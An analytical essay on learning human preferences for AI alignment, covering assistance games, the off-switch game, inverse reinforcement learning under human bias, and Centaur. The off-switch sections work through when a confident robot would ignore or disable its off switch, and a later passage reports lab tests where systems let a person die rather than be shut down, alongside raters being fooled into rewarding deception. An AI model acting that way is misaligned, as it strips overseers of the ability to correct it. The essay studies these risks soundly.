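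In other games, a robot that assumes the person is ignoring it can be impossible to correct. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot are building one of two shapes, A or B, from blocks, and only the person knows which. At one point, A needs the next block at the side, while for B the side and the top are equally good. The person wants A and puts her block at the side. A robot that assumes she is ignoring it works out that someone building B would do the same half the time. If it gave A a 25% chance beforehand, it now gives A 40%, which still makes B more likely, so it finishes B. Whenever it starts out more than two-thirds sure of B, nothing she does can stop it.

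The remedy is for the robot to expect the person to choose moves that show what she wants. Someone who wanted B would have put the block on top to make that clear, so a block at the side must mean A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac note that this fits current cognitive science accounts of how people teach and learn. Other researchers have worried that such a robot will go wrong if the person isn't trying to teach. The reply is that the robot at least responds more to what she does, which gives her more control.

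Until recently, researchers had solved only assistance games with a handful of possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant for a building game based on Minecraft, with over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant watches a player start a house and joins in. A simulated player working alone completed about 71% of a house with 200 building actions. When the assistant helped, the player took only 158 actions and the two completed about 80%. The assistant also reduced the work of real players, who rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human.

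Laidlaw and colleagues say that an accurate model of the human is essential, but building one doesn't necessarily require psychologists. Their best model combines imitation learning with a search through possible moves, and doesn't start from a psychological theory of how people build.

### What the loser of a chess game wanted

The robot learns about a person's preferences by asking how likely someone with those preferences would be to do what she just did. If θ stands for one possible set of preferences, the rule is:

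P(θ | action) ∝ P(action | θ) × P(θ)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and P(θ) is the probability the robot assigned to those preferences beforehand. P(action | θ) describes how people turn preferences into actions. An engineer who gives this term any value is making a claim about psychology, even if no psychologist was involved.

Russell's example is a chess player who loses because she made a mistake. A machine that assumes she is perfectly rational has to conclude that she wanted to lose. Even if it was 99% sure at first that she wanted to win, a move that lets her opponent force a win would make it certain that she wanted to lose. If it instead assumes that players who want to win make such a move one time in 20, and players who want to lose make it half the time, it remains about 91% sure that she wants to win.

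In 2017 Russell wrote that robots could probably learn from non-rational behaviour "only with the aid of much better cognitive models of humans". By 2022 he had dropped the "probably" and said that the machine "must take into account the actual cognitive mechanisms of humans". He doesn't prove this in either essay. Researchers have since studied what a machine can infer without knowing those mechanisms, but the chess example shows that it can't assume that people are perfectly rational.

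Besides making mistakes, people can't compare every possible future, so they work through layers of subgoals. As Russell points out, nobody writes an essay by considering every possible sequence of words. A writer decides to start the introduction, thinks of a sentence, then chooses words and presses keys. A machine that treats each keystroke as a direct attempt at the best possible future will misinterpret most of them. Russell thinks the machine probably needs a good deal of knowledge about what these layers are and how people use them.

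Preferences also change. A machine that serves someone for years has to decide whether to satisfy the preferences she has now, the ones she will have later, or some average. It may also be able to change her preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy. Russell's 2017 answer was to have the machine maximise her original reward function, so that it would gain nothing by changing her preferences. That prevents the manipulation, but it also means a child's assistant would keep serving the preferences the child had at five. Russell wrote in 2022 that preference change seems fundamentally important, because newborns lack the rich preferences of adults.

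*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows preferences to change from round to round but fixes the whole sequence before the game begins. This leaves out the case that worries Russell, in which the assistant influences what people want. Distinguishing manipulation from the changes that come with growing up requires knowing how people come to want things.

### The off-switch game

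A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to disable its off switch even without a survival instinct because, as Russell says, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) asks whether uncertainty about the objective would remove that reason.

In their game, a robot considering an action has three options. It can act at once, switch itself off, or defer, which means announcing the action and letting a person decide whether to switch the robot off. Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and that the person knows which.

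- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a person who never errs is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she stops the action only when it is bad.

So the robot does best by leaving the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the person always decides correctly, deferring to them is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action might be either good or bad.

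Now suppose she makes the wrong decision at a rate *e*. She lets a good action go ahead with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e

| Her error rate | Deferring | Acting at once | Better for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 2 | Defer |
| 20% | 4 | 2 | Defer |
| 40% | 2 | 2 | Equal |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | Act |

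The argument for deferring fails when the person's error rate is above 40%, because the robot would be wrong only 40% of the time if it simply acted. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot should defer only to someone who errs less often than it would. If it is 90% sure that the action is good, the person has to be wrong less than 10% of the time, and if it is 99% sure, less than 1%.

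Sometimes this is the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. The same result is dangerous when the robot's confidence is misplaced, because the robot will ignore the person who could have corrected it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a robot that is too uncertain will wait for permission but be too inefficient to be useful.

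The guarantee therefore rests on a claim about human psychology, that people judge a machine's proposals well enough. The 2016 analysis uses a simple model of human error, in which the chance of a wrong decision is

1 / (1 + exp(|U| / β))

Here |U| is the size of the gain or loss and β measures how erratic the person is. In this model, someone who is wrong 40% of the time when 10 points are at stake is wrong only 1.7% of the time when 100 are. Real people may not follow this pattern, because a high-stakes proposal may also be complicated and unfamiliar, which may make errors more likely. It would take experiments with people, rather than the formula, to settle which effect is larger.

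In the game, the off switch is also the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself what to do.

### What if there is nothing to find?

An assistance game assumes that the human knows her own reward function, but most people couldn't write theirs down. Russell replied in 2017 that people can know something in the sense of acting as if they knew it. English speakers, for example, can hear the difference between "cat" and "cut" without being able to state the acoustic rule.

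That answers the worry that people can't state their preferences, but they may also lack preferences of the required kind. Someone with circular preferences doesn't act as if she had a utility function, so the machine can't find one. Russell accepts in his slides that real people have inconsistent preferences, and he says that researchers can extend assistance games to people who don't know what they want. But a key assumption of the off-switch game is that people are approximately rational, and the more inconsistent they are, the less its proofs apply to them.

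*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) relaxes part of the assumption by allowing for incomplete preferences, where someone neither prefers one of two options nor considers them equally good. It also describes each possible user by her tastes and her degree of bounded rationality, so the assistant has to infer both from the same messages. Others question whether preferences are the right target. For example, Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, want machines to consider whether an end is worth pursuing, even if people want it.

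People also want different things, so Russell suggests that a machine could learn a separate model for each person and make trade-offs where their preferences conflict. He thinks billions of models are feasible because Facebook already keeps over two billion profiles. This shows that a company can store that many models, but a machine may learn little about what someone wants from a profile that predicts what she will click on.

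### Why not just ask?

We could ask the loser in the chess example whether she wanted to lose, but Russell counts her answer as behaviour too. In his 2022 essay, the evidence about people's preferences includes commands, requests and permissions, and even inaction and the things people have built.

This answers the objection partly by definition, but what people say does also come from a mind that forgets things, misjudges them and can't foresee every consequence. Midas was asked what he wanted and still chose badly. The same problem affects chatbots trained on human ratings. Laidlaw and colleagues note that raters can be fooled into approving unhelpful answers, which rewards a system for deceiving them. In ERR Novaator's interview *TI pioneer*, Russell likewise complains that chatbots trained to please users give them the answers they expect, even false ones.

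Still, the objection weakens Russell's case. It takes far less psychology to understand a player who says "I wanted to win" than to infer from a lost game that the player wanted to win. A machine that can ask good questions may need a detailed model of the mind only where people's answers are unreliable, and Russell doesn't say how often they are.

### Has Russell changed his mind?

The Information's October 2026 interview with Russell is titled *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to a summary in InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he now regrets using the word "alignment" and thinks a machine that knows exactly what people want is unattainable. But he had already written in 2017 that the machine might never become completely certain. He is rejecting the idea that engineers can align a system once and then leave it to run.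 He also told ERR Novaator that he still favours machines that are never fully sure of their objective, and that he had failed to notice the problem with the standard model when he wrote the first edition of his textbook.

He now puts more public emphasis on regulation. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he argues that developers should have to show that a system is safe before they release it, as aircraft makers do.

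The larger change is that he now also worries about bad objectives that nobody chose. In 2022 he expected bad objectives to be ones that people had put into the machine. In an interview with Sinha, *‘AI was trained to imitate humans. It has learnt the survival instinct’*, he says that systems trained to imitate people are acquiring human-like objectives, including a strong desire to survive, and pursuing them for themselves. He bases this on laboratory tests in which systems chose to let a person die rather than be switched off, though a choice in a test doesn't establish a lasting desire.

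In 2017 Russell expected the vast written and filmed record of human life to help machines learn what people value. If he is right about imitation, training on that record can produce a flaw he warned about at the time, where a robot that watches people drink coffee comes to want coffee itself.

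## Can a machine infer what people want without knowing how they err?

To learn what people value from a record of what they do, a machine has to reason backwards from behaviour to preferences. The usual method is inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell described in 1998 and developed with Andrew Ng in 2000. Ordinary reinforcement learning goes from rewards to behaviour, and the inverse version goes from behaviour to rewards:

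1. Start with a guess at the person's reward function.
2. Predict how someone with that reward function would act in her situation.
3. Compare the prediction with what she did.
4. Adjust the guess so that her actions become more likely, and repeat.

According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell wanted to use inverse reinforcement learning to model how people and animals learn, and to give machines a reward function that makes them good at a task. A machine that only copies a person repeats her mistakes and has little to go on in situations she never faced, but if it knows what she wanted, it can look for a better way to get it.

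Step 2 needs a theory of how people turn preferences into actions. Most researchers have used a very simple one.

### The Boltzmann-rational model

The Boltzmann-rational model assumes that people choose better options more often, with errors that are random and grow rarer as the stakes rise:

P(a) = exp(β × R(a)) / Σ exp(β × R(b))

R(a) is the reward from option *a*, and the sum runs over all the options. If an action has later consequences, R(a) includes the reward the person can expect from them. β measures how consistently she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best. The off-switch game used the same formula for human error, but there a higher β meant a more erratic person. The idea came from psychology, where R. Duncan Luce set out a choice rule of this kind in 1959.

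Suppose someone in a canteen picks cake over fruit 80% of the time. With two options, the formula reduces to

R(cake) − R(fruit) = ln(0.8 / 0.2) / β

With β = 1, she prefers cake by 1.39 units, and a machine that relies on this will bring her cake.

Suppose the sight of the cake adds 2 units to its appeal at the moment of choice, and she later wishes she had resisted. The 80% then reflects her preference plus the temptation, so R(cake) + 2 − R(fruit) = 1.39. She actually prefers fruit by 0.61, and away from the counter she would choose it about 65% of the time. Watching her for longer won't expose the mistake, because both accounts predict that she will keep picking cake 80% of the time. Changing β doesn't help either, because the machine still infers a preference for cake, of 0.69 at β = 2 and 2.77 at β = 0.5.

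Language models depend on the same formula. Developers usually show people two answers and ask which is better. They then train a reward model, a program that scores answers, to predict the choices. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, write out the standard assumption:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (r(A) − r(B))))

This is the cake formula with answers in place of desserts, and r is the score. Developers typically use one β for all raters and questions, which treats every departure from a rater's real preferences as random noise. If raters share a weakness for something they wouldn't endorse on reflection, the reward model will score it as something they want. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) notes the assumption that raters choose rationally and in line with their long-term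 aims.

### Why behaviour alone can't settle it

The cake example has one unknown preference and one possible bias. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied the general case, in which the machine knows nothing about either. They use the word "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including all her reasoning and biases. Her behaviour shows only what the planner and the reward function produce together. Take someone who always chooses cake:

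| Her reward function | Her planner | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Favours cake | Picks what she wants most | Takes the cake |
| Favours fruit | Picks what she wants least | Takes the cake |
| Favours nothing | Takes cake regardless of what she wants | Takes the cake |

Every possible reward function fits her behaviour, because each can be paired with a planner that ignores it and does what she does. The one-line proof assumes that the machine already knows what she would do in every possible situation, so further observation can't help.

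Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward, like doubling every utility, doesn't change which action is best. If two reward functions recommend the same action in one setting, researchers can tell them apart by watching a rational person in other settings. Neither point resolves the ambiguity when the person's rationality is itself unknown. The machine also has no safe option, because whatever it does, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest loss possible.

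Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs an explanation, as Legg and Hutter did for environments. Their argument has three steps:

1. Running the planner on the reward function gives the person's behaviour. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself.
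2. The silly explanations come close to this minimum. "She does this, whatever she wants" is a description of her behaviour plus a few instructions.
3. A sensible explanation must also specify where she errs and by how much. For example, anchoring seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full account of her biases would need many figures like that.

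A preference for simplicity would then favour the silly explanations. But the third step is a conjecture and may be wrong. If her brain computes choices from preferences and biases, the shortest description of her behaviour may already contain both, and spelling them out would add little to its length. The sensible explanation would then be about as simple as the silly ones.

A tie would still leave the machine without an answer. The second row of the table doesn't depend on the conjecture. Anyone can turn a sensible explanation into its opposite by putting a minus sign in front of both the reward function and the planner. This makes the program only slightly longer, so the machine can't use simplicity to tell what she most wants from what she most wants to avoid.

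Armstrong and Mindermann also considered other measures of simplicity. Including running time in the measure doesn't remove the silly explanations, since some run about as fast as a program that just reproduces the behaviour. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't work, because some silly explanations have a trivial planner and others have a trivial reward function. A rule that the two must be similarly complex would exclude these, but combining one silly explanation for some situations with another for the rest could satisfy it.

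### Assumptions that would help

People constantly judge what others want and when they make mistakes, and these judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions because observation alone can't supply them. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that statements about what is don't imply what ought to be.

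One way to add information is to look at how a person reaches a decision. In an example from their appendix, Alice has a strong hand at poker, and Bob, who has been playing very confidently, can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens. Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that he is unlikely to hold the tens. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he does hold them. Exactly opposite reward functions would thus lead to the same action. A record of her reasoning would distinguish them, since in the first case she calculates from the cards and in the second she studies Bob. But researchers would first have to know which processes in her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob.

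Resource rationality is another possible constraint. It would explain many apparent errors as sensible shortcuts and so narrow the range of plausible planners. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this approach extremely difficult in practice. They also object that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's, which they are not.

Later researchers have mostly worked around the theorem rather than disputed it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) assumes that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. This isn't enough, because someone who always seeks the worst outcome is also consistent, so the paper also assumes either that the person is close to optimal or that the machine knows what she wanted in some of the cases. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia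 and Dragan, 2022) assumes that the correct model of the person would identify a single reward function, then examines what happens when the machine's model is slightly wrong.

These are reasonable ways to make progress, since nobody needs to build a machine without assumptions. The theorem is a bigger problem for the claim that psychology will supply what is missing. A psychologist's data, whether choices, response times or answers to questions, are also behaviour, so they can narrow down the planner only after someone has decided what counts as an error.

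### Experiments with biased choosers

Some researchers had built specific human errors into the planner before the theorem appeared. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, modelled people who discount the future hyperbolically, so that a reward loses value quickly at first as the delay grows, then more slowly. Suppose a delay of *d* days divides a reward's value by 1 + *d*. Then $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 today, so a person prefers $100 today. But $110 in 31 days is worth about $3.44 and $100 in 30 days about $3.23, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. When day 30 comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

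Evans and colleagues tested their program on a small grid of streets with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. A walker heads for the cafe but goes into a donut store on the way. This isn't the best route to either place, so a Boltzmann-rational model can explain it only as noise. Their program also allows for walkers who don't foresee the temptation, walkers who take a longer route to avoid it, and walkers with false beliefs, such as thinking the noodle shop is open when it's closed.

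In one experiment the walker ate donuts twice and went to the cafe once, by the longer route. The program gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the cafe, while a version that did not account for temptation inferred a preference for donuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% said the walker preferred the cafe. Evans and colleagues present this as agreement, but the evidence is weak because their seven-point margin of error includes an even split. In another experiment, with a clearer result, the researchers first showed 120 people evidence that the walker liked the cafe, and these people then rated temptation as the best explanation for the stop at the donut store. However, both experiments used onlookers' judgments of an imaginary walker as the standard.

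Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases instead of specifying them. They simulated 12 demonstrators moving around grids of 14 by 14 squares. Some demonstrators had systematic biases, some had random errors and some had both. Seven squares in each grid carried a reward or a penalty, and a neural network had to infer these from 8,000 demonstrations. The researchers scored the network by how much a perfect planner would earn by relying on the inferred rewards, as a share of the maximum.

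| Assumption about the demonstrator | Average score |
|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 67.0% |
| Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Unknown planner, learned from a near-optimal starting point | 86.4% |
| Unknown planner, learned first from cases with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Unknown planner, with no such help | 2.6% |

The last row is as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. In the other rows, learning the planner beat assuming one, but the neural network was an imprecise planner. For a demonstrator who made no errors, the network scored 86.9% even when it had learned from known rewards, while an exact planning program scored 98.1%.

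The exact program treated everyone as nearly optimal, yet it scored between 96% and 99% on four of the five demonstrators who had a systematic bias but made no random errors. It scored 8.7% on a demonstrator who made only random errors. In these simple grids, ignoring random errors could lower the score far more than ignoring bias, which is a point in favour of the Boltzmann-rational model.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) asked how well a machine could infer what a person wants if it knew the person's bias exactly. They used simulated people because researchers don't know a real person's true reward function and so can't check an inference about it. To their surprise, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality they tried could make behaviour more informative than perfect rationality would. But this was at the most favourable strength of each bias, and many other settings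 made inference worse.

In the cake example, a perfectly rational person always takes the cake, whether she likes it slightly more than fruit or much more, but a Boltzmann-rational person sometimes takes the fruit, and a machine can infer the strength of her preference from how often she does. Short-sightedness can help in a similar way. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars in much the same way whatever they wanted, so the machine learned almost nothing. Drivers who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and watching them removed about half of the machine's uncertainty.

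The benefit disappears if the machine has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, the result could be worse than if the machine had not watched them at all. A machine that is undecided between cake and fruit might ask, but one that has misread 80% of a thousand choices is confident in the wrong answer. The model didn't have to be perfect, though. Results were often much better than with the Boltzmann-rational model when the type of bias was known but not its strength, or when the model assumed one kind of short-sightedness and the person had another.

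Hong and colleagues turned this into mathematics. In the worst case, they proved, a model of the person can be almost perfect everywhere and still lead to a hugely wrong reward function. The person in the proof departs from the model at exactly the actions that the machine happens to observe, which would be a remarkable coincidence. Under a further condition, they proved a more hopeful result about the average case:

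Expected squared error in the reward function ≤ (2 / c) × error in the human model

The error in the human model is a standard measure of how far its predicted probabilities are from the real ones. The number *c* is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the rewards. The condition roughly rules out reversals, such as someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla switching to vanilla when chocolate becomes more rewarding. Hong and colleagues found that even a simple navigation problem can violate this seemingly mild condition.

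The researchers also collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The machine had to infer where they were trying to land. Its error fell steadily as the researchers replaced its model of a near-perfect pilot with a more human one. The task was easy, with a single unknown number, and the "human" was a program trained to imitate all ten players.

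### Work from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies deal with people who are still learning, look only a short way ahead, or use rules of thumb. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell co-wrote, considers someone who is still finding out which films she likes. Suppose the machine assumes only that her choices become, on average, nearly as good as always choosing her favourite kind. It can then identify her favourite by guessing that it is the kind she chose most recently, but the paper proves that no method can reliably recover how much she likes the other kinds.

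If the machine assumes instead that she follows the Boltzmann formula, with estimates that converge on her true tastes, it can also recover the strengths of her preferences by counting how often she picks each option. The guarantee holds only if this stronger assumption about her psychology is true.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied 52 participants crossing roads on foot and 47 overtaking cars on a highway, both in simulation. The standard method assumes that people add up rewards over the whole future. Kim and colleagues' program learns one reward function for each task and several planners that look different distances ahead, then estimates which planners people rely on in each situation. On maps and traffic scenarios not used in training, it predicted 64.7% of the pedestrians' actions,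 compared with 54.9% for the standard method. For drivers, the figures were 71.8% and 62.9%.

These are large gains in predicting what people would do, but the better psychology did not much change the account of what they wanted, since the reward function was consistent with the one the standard method found. Both methods may be right about what the participants wanted, or they may share a mistake, and nobody has an independent record to check them against. Researchers are also trying to infer other mental limits from behaviour. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) deals with attention and draws on the resource-rational idea that people plan with a simplified picture of their surroundings.

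In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) tried to model how individuals make a moral decision. Participants chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, given facts such as each patient's dependents, drinking habits and expected years of life gained. Earlier interviews had shown that people use shortcuts. Some care whether a patient has any dependents but not how many, and some just count the factors favoring each patient.

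Their model therefore has two stages. It first edits each fact, for example by ignoring it or by turning a number into a yes or no. It then adds up the results for each patient and compares the totals. One version compares them with the same logistic formula that developers use for pairs of answers. Cousins and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person and tested it on choices it hadn't seen. They also tested the model on five simulated people who used the shortcuts from the interviews.

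| Model | 15 participants | 40 participants | 5 simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

For real people, the two-stage model was at most one percentage point more accurate than logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each fact a fixed weight. Accuracy varied far more than that between participants. The gain was clearer for simulated people, whose shortcuts the two-stage model can represent.

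The more important difference is how the models would treat new cases. One participant treated having one dependent very differently from having none, but hardly distinguished between one and two. The two-stage model captured this pattern and logistic regression did not, although their overall accuracy was similar (78% and 76%). If one patient had one dependent and another had four, logistic regression would add weight for each extra dependent, but the participant probably wouldn't.

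That is a good reason to model the process as well as the choice, but doing so still leaves open whether the participant ignored the number of dependents to save effort or because she thinks it shouldn't matter. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that their model describes how people would ideally decide, while people's actual choices sometimes break its rules.

### How good does the psychology have to be?

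The cake example gives a simple answer for a single bias. Suppose the temptation really is worth 2 units, and the machine assumes some other figure:

| Temptation the machine assumes | Preference it infers | Size of its error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the Boltzmann-rational model) | Cake by 1.39 | 2 |
| 1 | Cake by 0.39 | 1 |
| 2 | Fruit by 0.61 | 0 |
| 3 | Fruit by 1.61 | 1 |
| 4 | Fruit by 2.61 | 2 |

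Any figure between 0 and 4 is closer to the truth than the crude model, and any figure above 1.39 gets her the right dessert. A psychological model is therefore more accurate than the crude one if it has the direction of the bias right and overestimates its size by less than a factor of two. This condition is fairly easy to meet, and it fits the finding of Chan and colleagues that a model with the right type of bias but the wrong strength is often good enough.

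A correction can also do harm. If this person feels a temptation of only 0.5, she really does prefer cake, by 0.89. A machine that assumes a temptation of 2 will bring her fruit, when the crude model would have correctly brought cake. A laboratory average could easily be that far off for an individual. Real decisions may also involve several biases at once, and correcting one while missing another that pulls the opposite way can make the result worse.

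It isn't yet known whether psychological models of real people meet this standard. Kim and colleagues and Cousins and colleagues measured how well their models predict choices, but models can predict choices equally well and still imply different wants, as the two accounts of the cake eater do. A better test would measure the bias separately. For example, researchers could have her order dessert a day ahead, when no cake is in sight. If she then orders fruit 65% of the time, but takes it only 20% of the time at the counter, the temptation is worth about 2 units. Even if the machine then had an excellent model of how she chooses, someone would still have to decide that the advance order shows what she wants and that the choice at the counter is the mistake. A person who enjoys her cake might say that the advance order is the mistake.

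## Do models trained on human data make a theory of the mind unnecessary?

Every model of the cake eater so far has started with a formula that a researcher wrote down. An engineer could instead train a large neural network on records of what people say and do, and the network could learn how temptation affects behavior without anyone needing to know what the biases are. This approach has worked so well in the rest of AI that anyone who wants to bring psychology back into the field has to explain why predicting people should be different from playing chess.

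### The bitter lesson

The best-known case for leaving theories of the mind out of machines comes from Richard Sutton, one of the pioneers of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods with more computation beat built-in human knowledge "by a large margin". He gave four examples:

| Area | What researchers built in | What beat it |
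|---|---|---|
| Chess | Human understanding of the game's structure | Massive search on special hardware |
| Go | Human knowledge and special features of the game | Search, plus learning from games the program played against itself |
| Speech recognition | Knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract | Statistical models, and later deep neural networks |
| Vision | Edges, cylinders and other hand-picked features | Deep neural networks |

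Sutton explains the pattern by the falling price of computation. Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power will stay fixed, in which case building in knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. But computation gets exponentially cheaper, so a rival using a general method soon has a far more powerful computer. The built-in knowledge then complicates the program and makes the extra power harder to use. After a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game complained that brute-force search wasn't how people played.

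He also applies the lesson to the study of minds. He writes that their contents are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or other agents. He argues that they should build in only the methods that let a machine discover such things for itself.

Sutton's argument leaves room for borrowing principles of learning from psychology. He objects to building in what people know, or think they know, about their own thinking. Reinforcement learning is one of the general methods he favors, and its central idea came from experiments on animals.

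His four areas also all have a measurable score, which he doesn't discuss. A program wins or loses a game, and a transcript can be checked against the recording. More computation helps because there is a score to improve. A machine that serves people has no such score for what they want, only stand-ins such as clicks and ratings. More computation can improve its results on those without making it better at giving people what they want.

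### Two forecasts that looked the other way

By 2026, systems built on large neural networks had solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, although their developers had not given them an explicit theory of how mathematicians think. Some leading researchers had expected progress to require more than this.

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) used findings from cognitive science to argue that human-like machines would have to go beyond the engineering trends of the time. They said such machines should build causal models that explain the world instead of just recognising patterns in it. The machines' learning should rest on intuitive theories of physics and psychology, which people use to guess that a stack of plates will fall or that a friend is annoyed. The machines should also combine familiar parts into new ideas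 and get better at learning itself, so that they could adapt quickly to new tasks.

Lake and colleagues' argument has been a poor guide to what engineers would have to add before machines became very capable. Larger networks and more training got machines much further than most people expected. But the argument was about learning and thinking *like people*, and proving a hard theorem is little evidence of that. A child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model needs. The networks may also have learned something like causal models or an intuitive psychology from all that text. If so, Lake and colleagues were right about what a machine has to know, but engineers did not need psychologists to build that knowledge in.

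In 2022 Russell forecast that within a decade the field would move away from end-to-end deep learning, in which a single network learns everything from raw input to final output. He expected a return to systems made of separate parts with clear meanings, based on logic and probability, with deep learning used mainly to connect them to images and sound. His reasons included the huge amounts of data networks needed and the advantage of improving a system by telling it something. He acknowledged that his view was "far from universally shared".

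More than four years into that decade, the swing hasn't come. The strongest general systems are still large networks. Some of them pass their proofs to a checker based on formal logic, which is a small step in the direction Russell expected, but the network still has to find the proof. People can now improve a language model's answers by telling it something, for example by giving it a document, and this didn't take the logical machinery he thought it would.

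Neither failure shows whether machines need a theory of people. Russell's forecast was about logic and probability, and he argues for cognitive models on other grounds. A network can excel at mathematics and still misjudge someone's reason for taking the cake.

### Centaur

The direct way to apply Sutton's lesson to people is to train a large network on human choices and compare it with psychologists' own models. Binz, Akata and colleagues did this in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), on a scale nobody had tried before. They collected 160 psychology experiments, with 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices, and rewrote each one as plain text. A typical transcript describes two slot machines, then lists which one the participant chose each time and how many points it gave.

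They then tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict the participants' responses. They left the original network unchanged and trained only a small set of added connections, equal to 0.15% of its size, which took about five days on one graphics processor. They called the result Centaur. They never had to specify how people choose, although psychologists had designed the experiments.

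For each response, the score is

−ln(probability the model gave to what the participant did)

A certain and correct prediction scores 0, and a coin-flip guess between two options scores 0.69, so lower is better. When Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants it hadn't seen, it averaged 0.44. Llama without the tuning averaged 0.58, and the specialised cognitive models averaged 0.56. These numbers are easier to read when converted back into the typical probability that each model gave to the actual response:

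| Test | Centaur | Llama before tuning | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar experiment with a new cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, a subject left out of the training data | 19% | 15% | – |

Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments where a comparison was available. Psychologists would call the gain a small effect, at 0.18 standard deviations of the scores for individual responses. Perhaps more surprisingly, Llama nearly matched the cognitive models before it was tuned into Centaur.

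The comparison also slightly favours Centaur. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that psychologists usually fit a model to one person and test it on that person's other choices, so testing on new people puts those models at a disadvantage. The test is still fair for anyone who wants a machine to cope with people it has no earlier data on.

### What the critics found

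A model can predict a person's choices well without behaving like that person. Suppose someone presses the left button 55 times and then, when it stops giving rewards, presses the right one 45 times. The rule "she'll do what she did last time" correctly predicts 98 of her last 99 presses. But if the same rule is used to generate the choices, starting with the left button, it never switches to the right.

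Namazova and colleagues therefore had Centaur play with its own earlier choices in the transcript instead of a person's. In one game, two slot machines paid off 80% and 20% of the time and swapped after 50 rounds. Centaur was better than untuned Llama at predicting the choices of a simulated learner, but it adapted to the swap less clearly when it played, and in some runs it never switched. In a card-sorting test that was not in its training data, it made many more errors than people do, both by sticking to an old rule and by abandoning a correct one. A specialised model was better than Centaur at both predicting people's choices and playing in that test.

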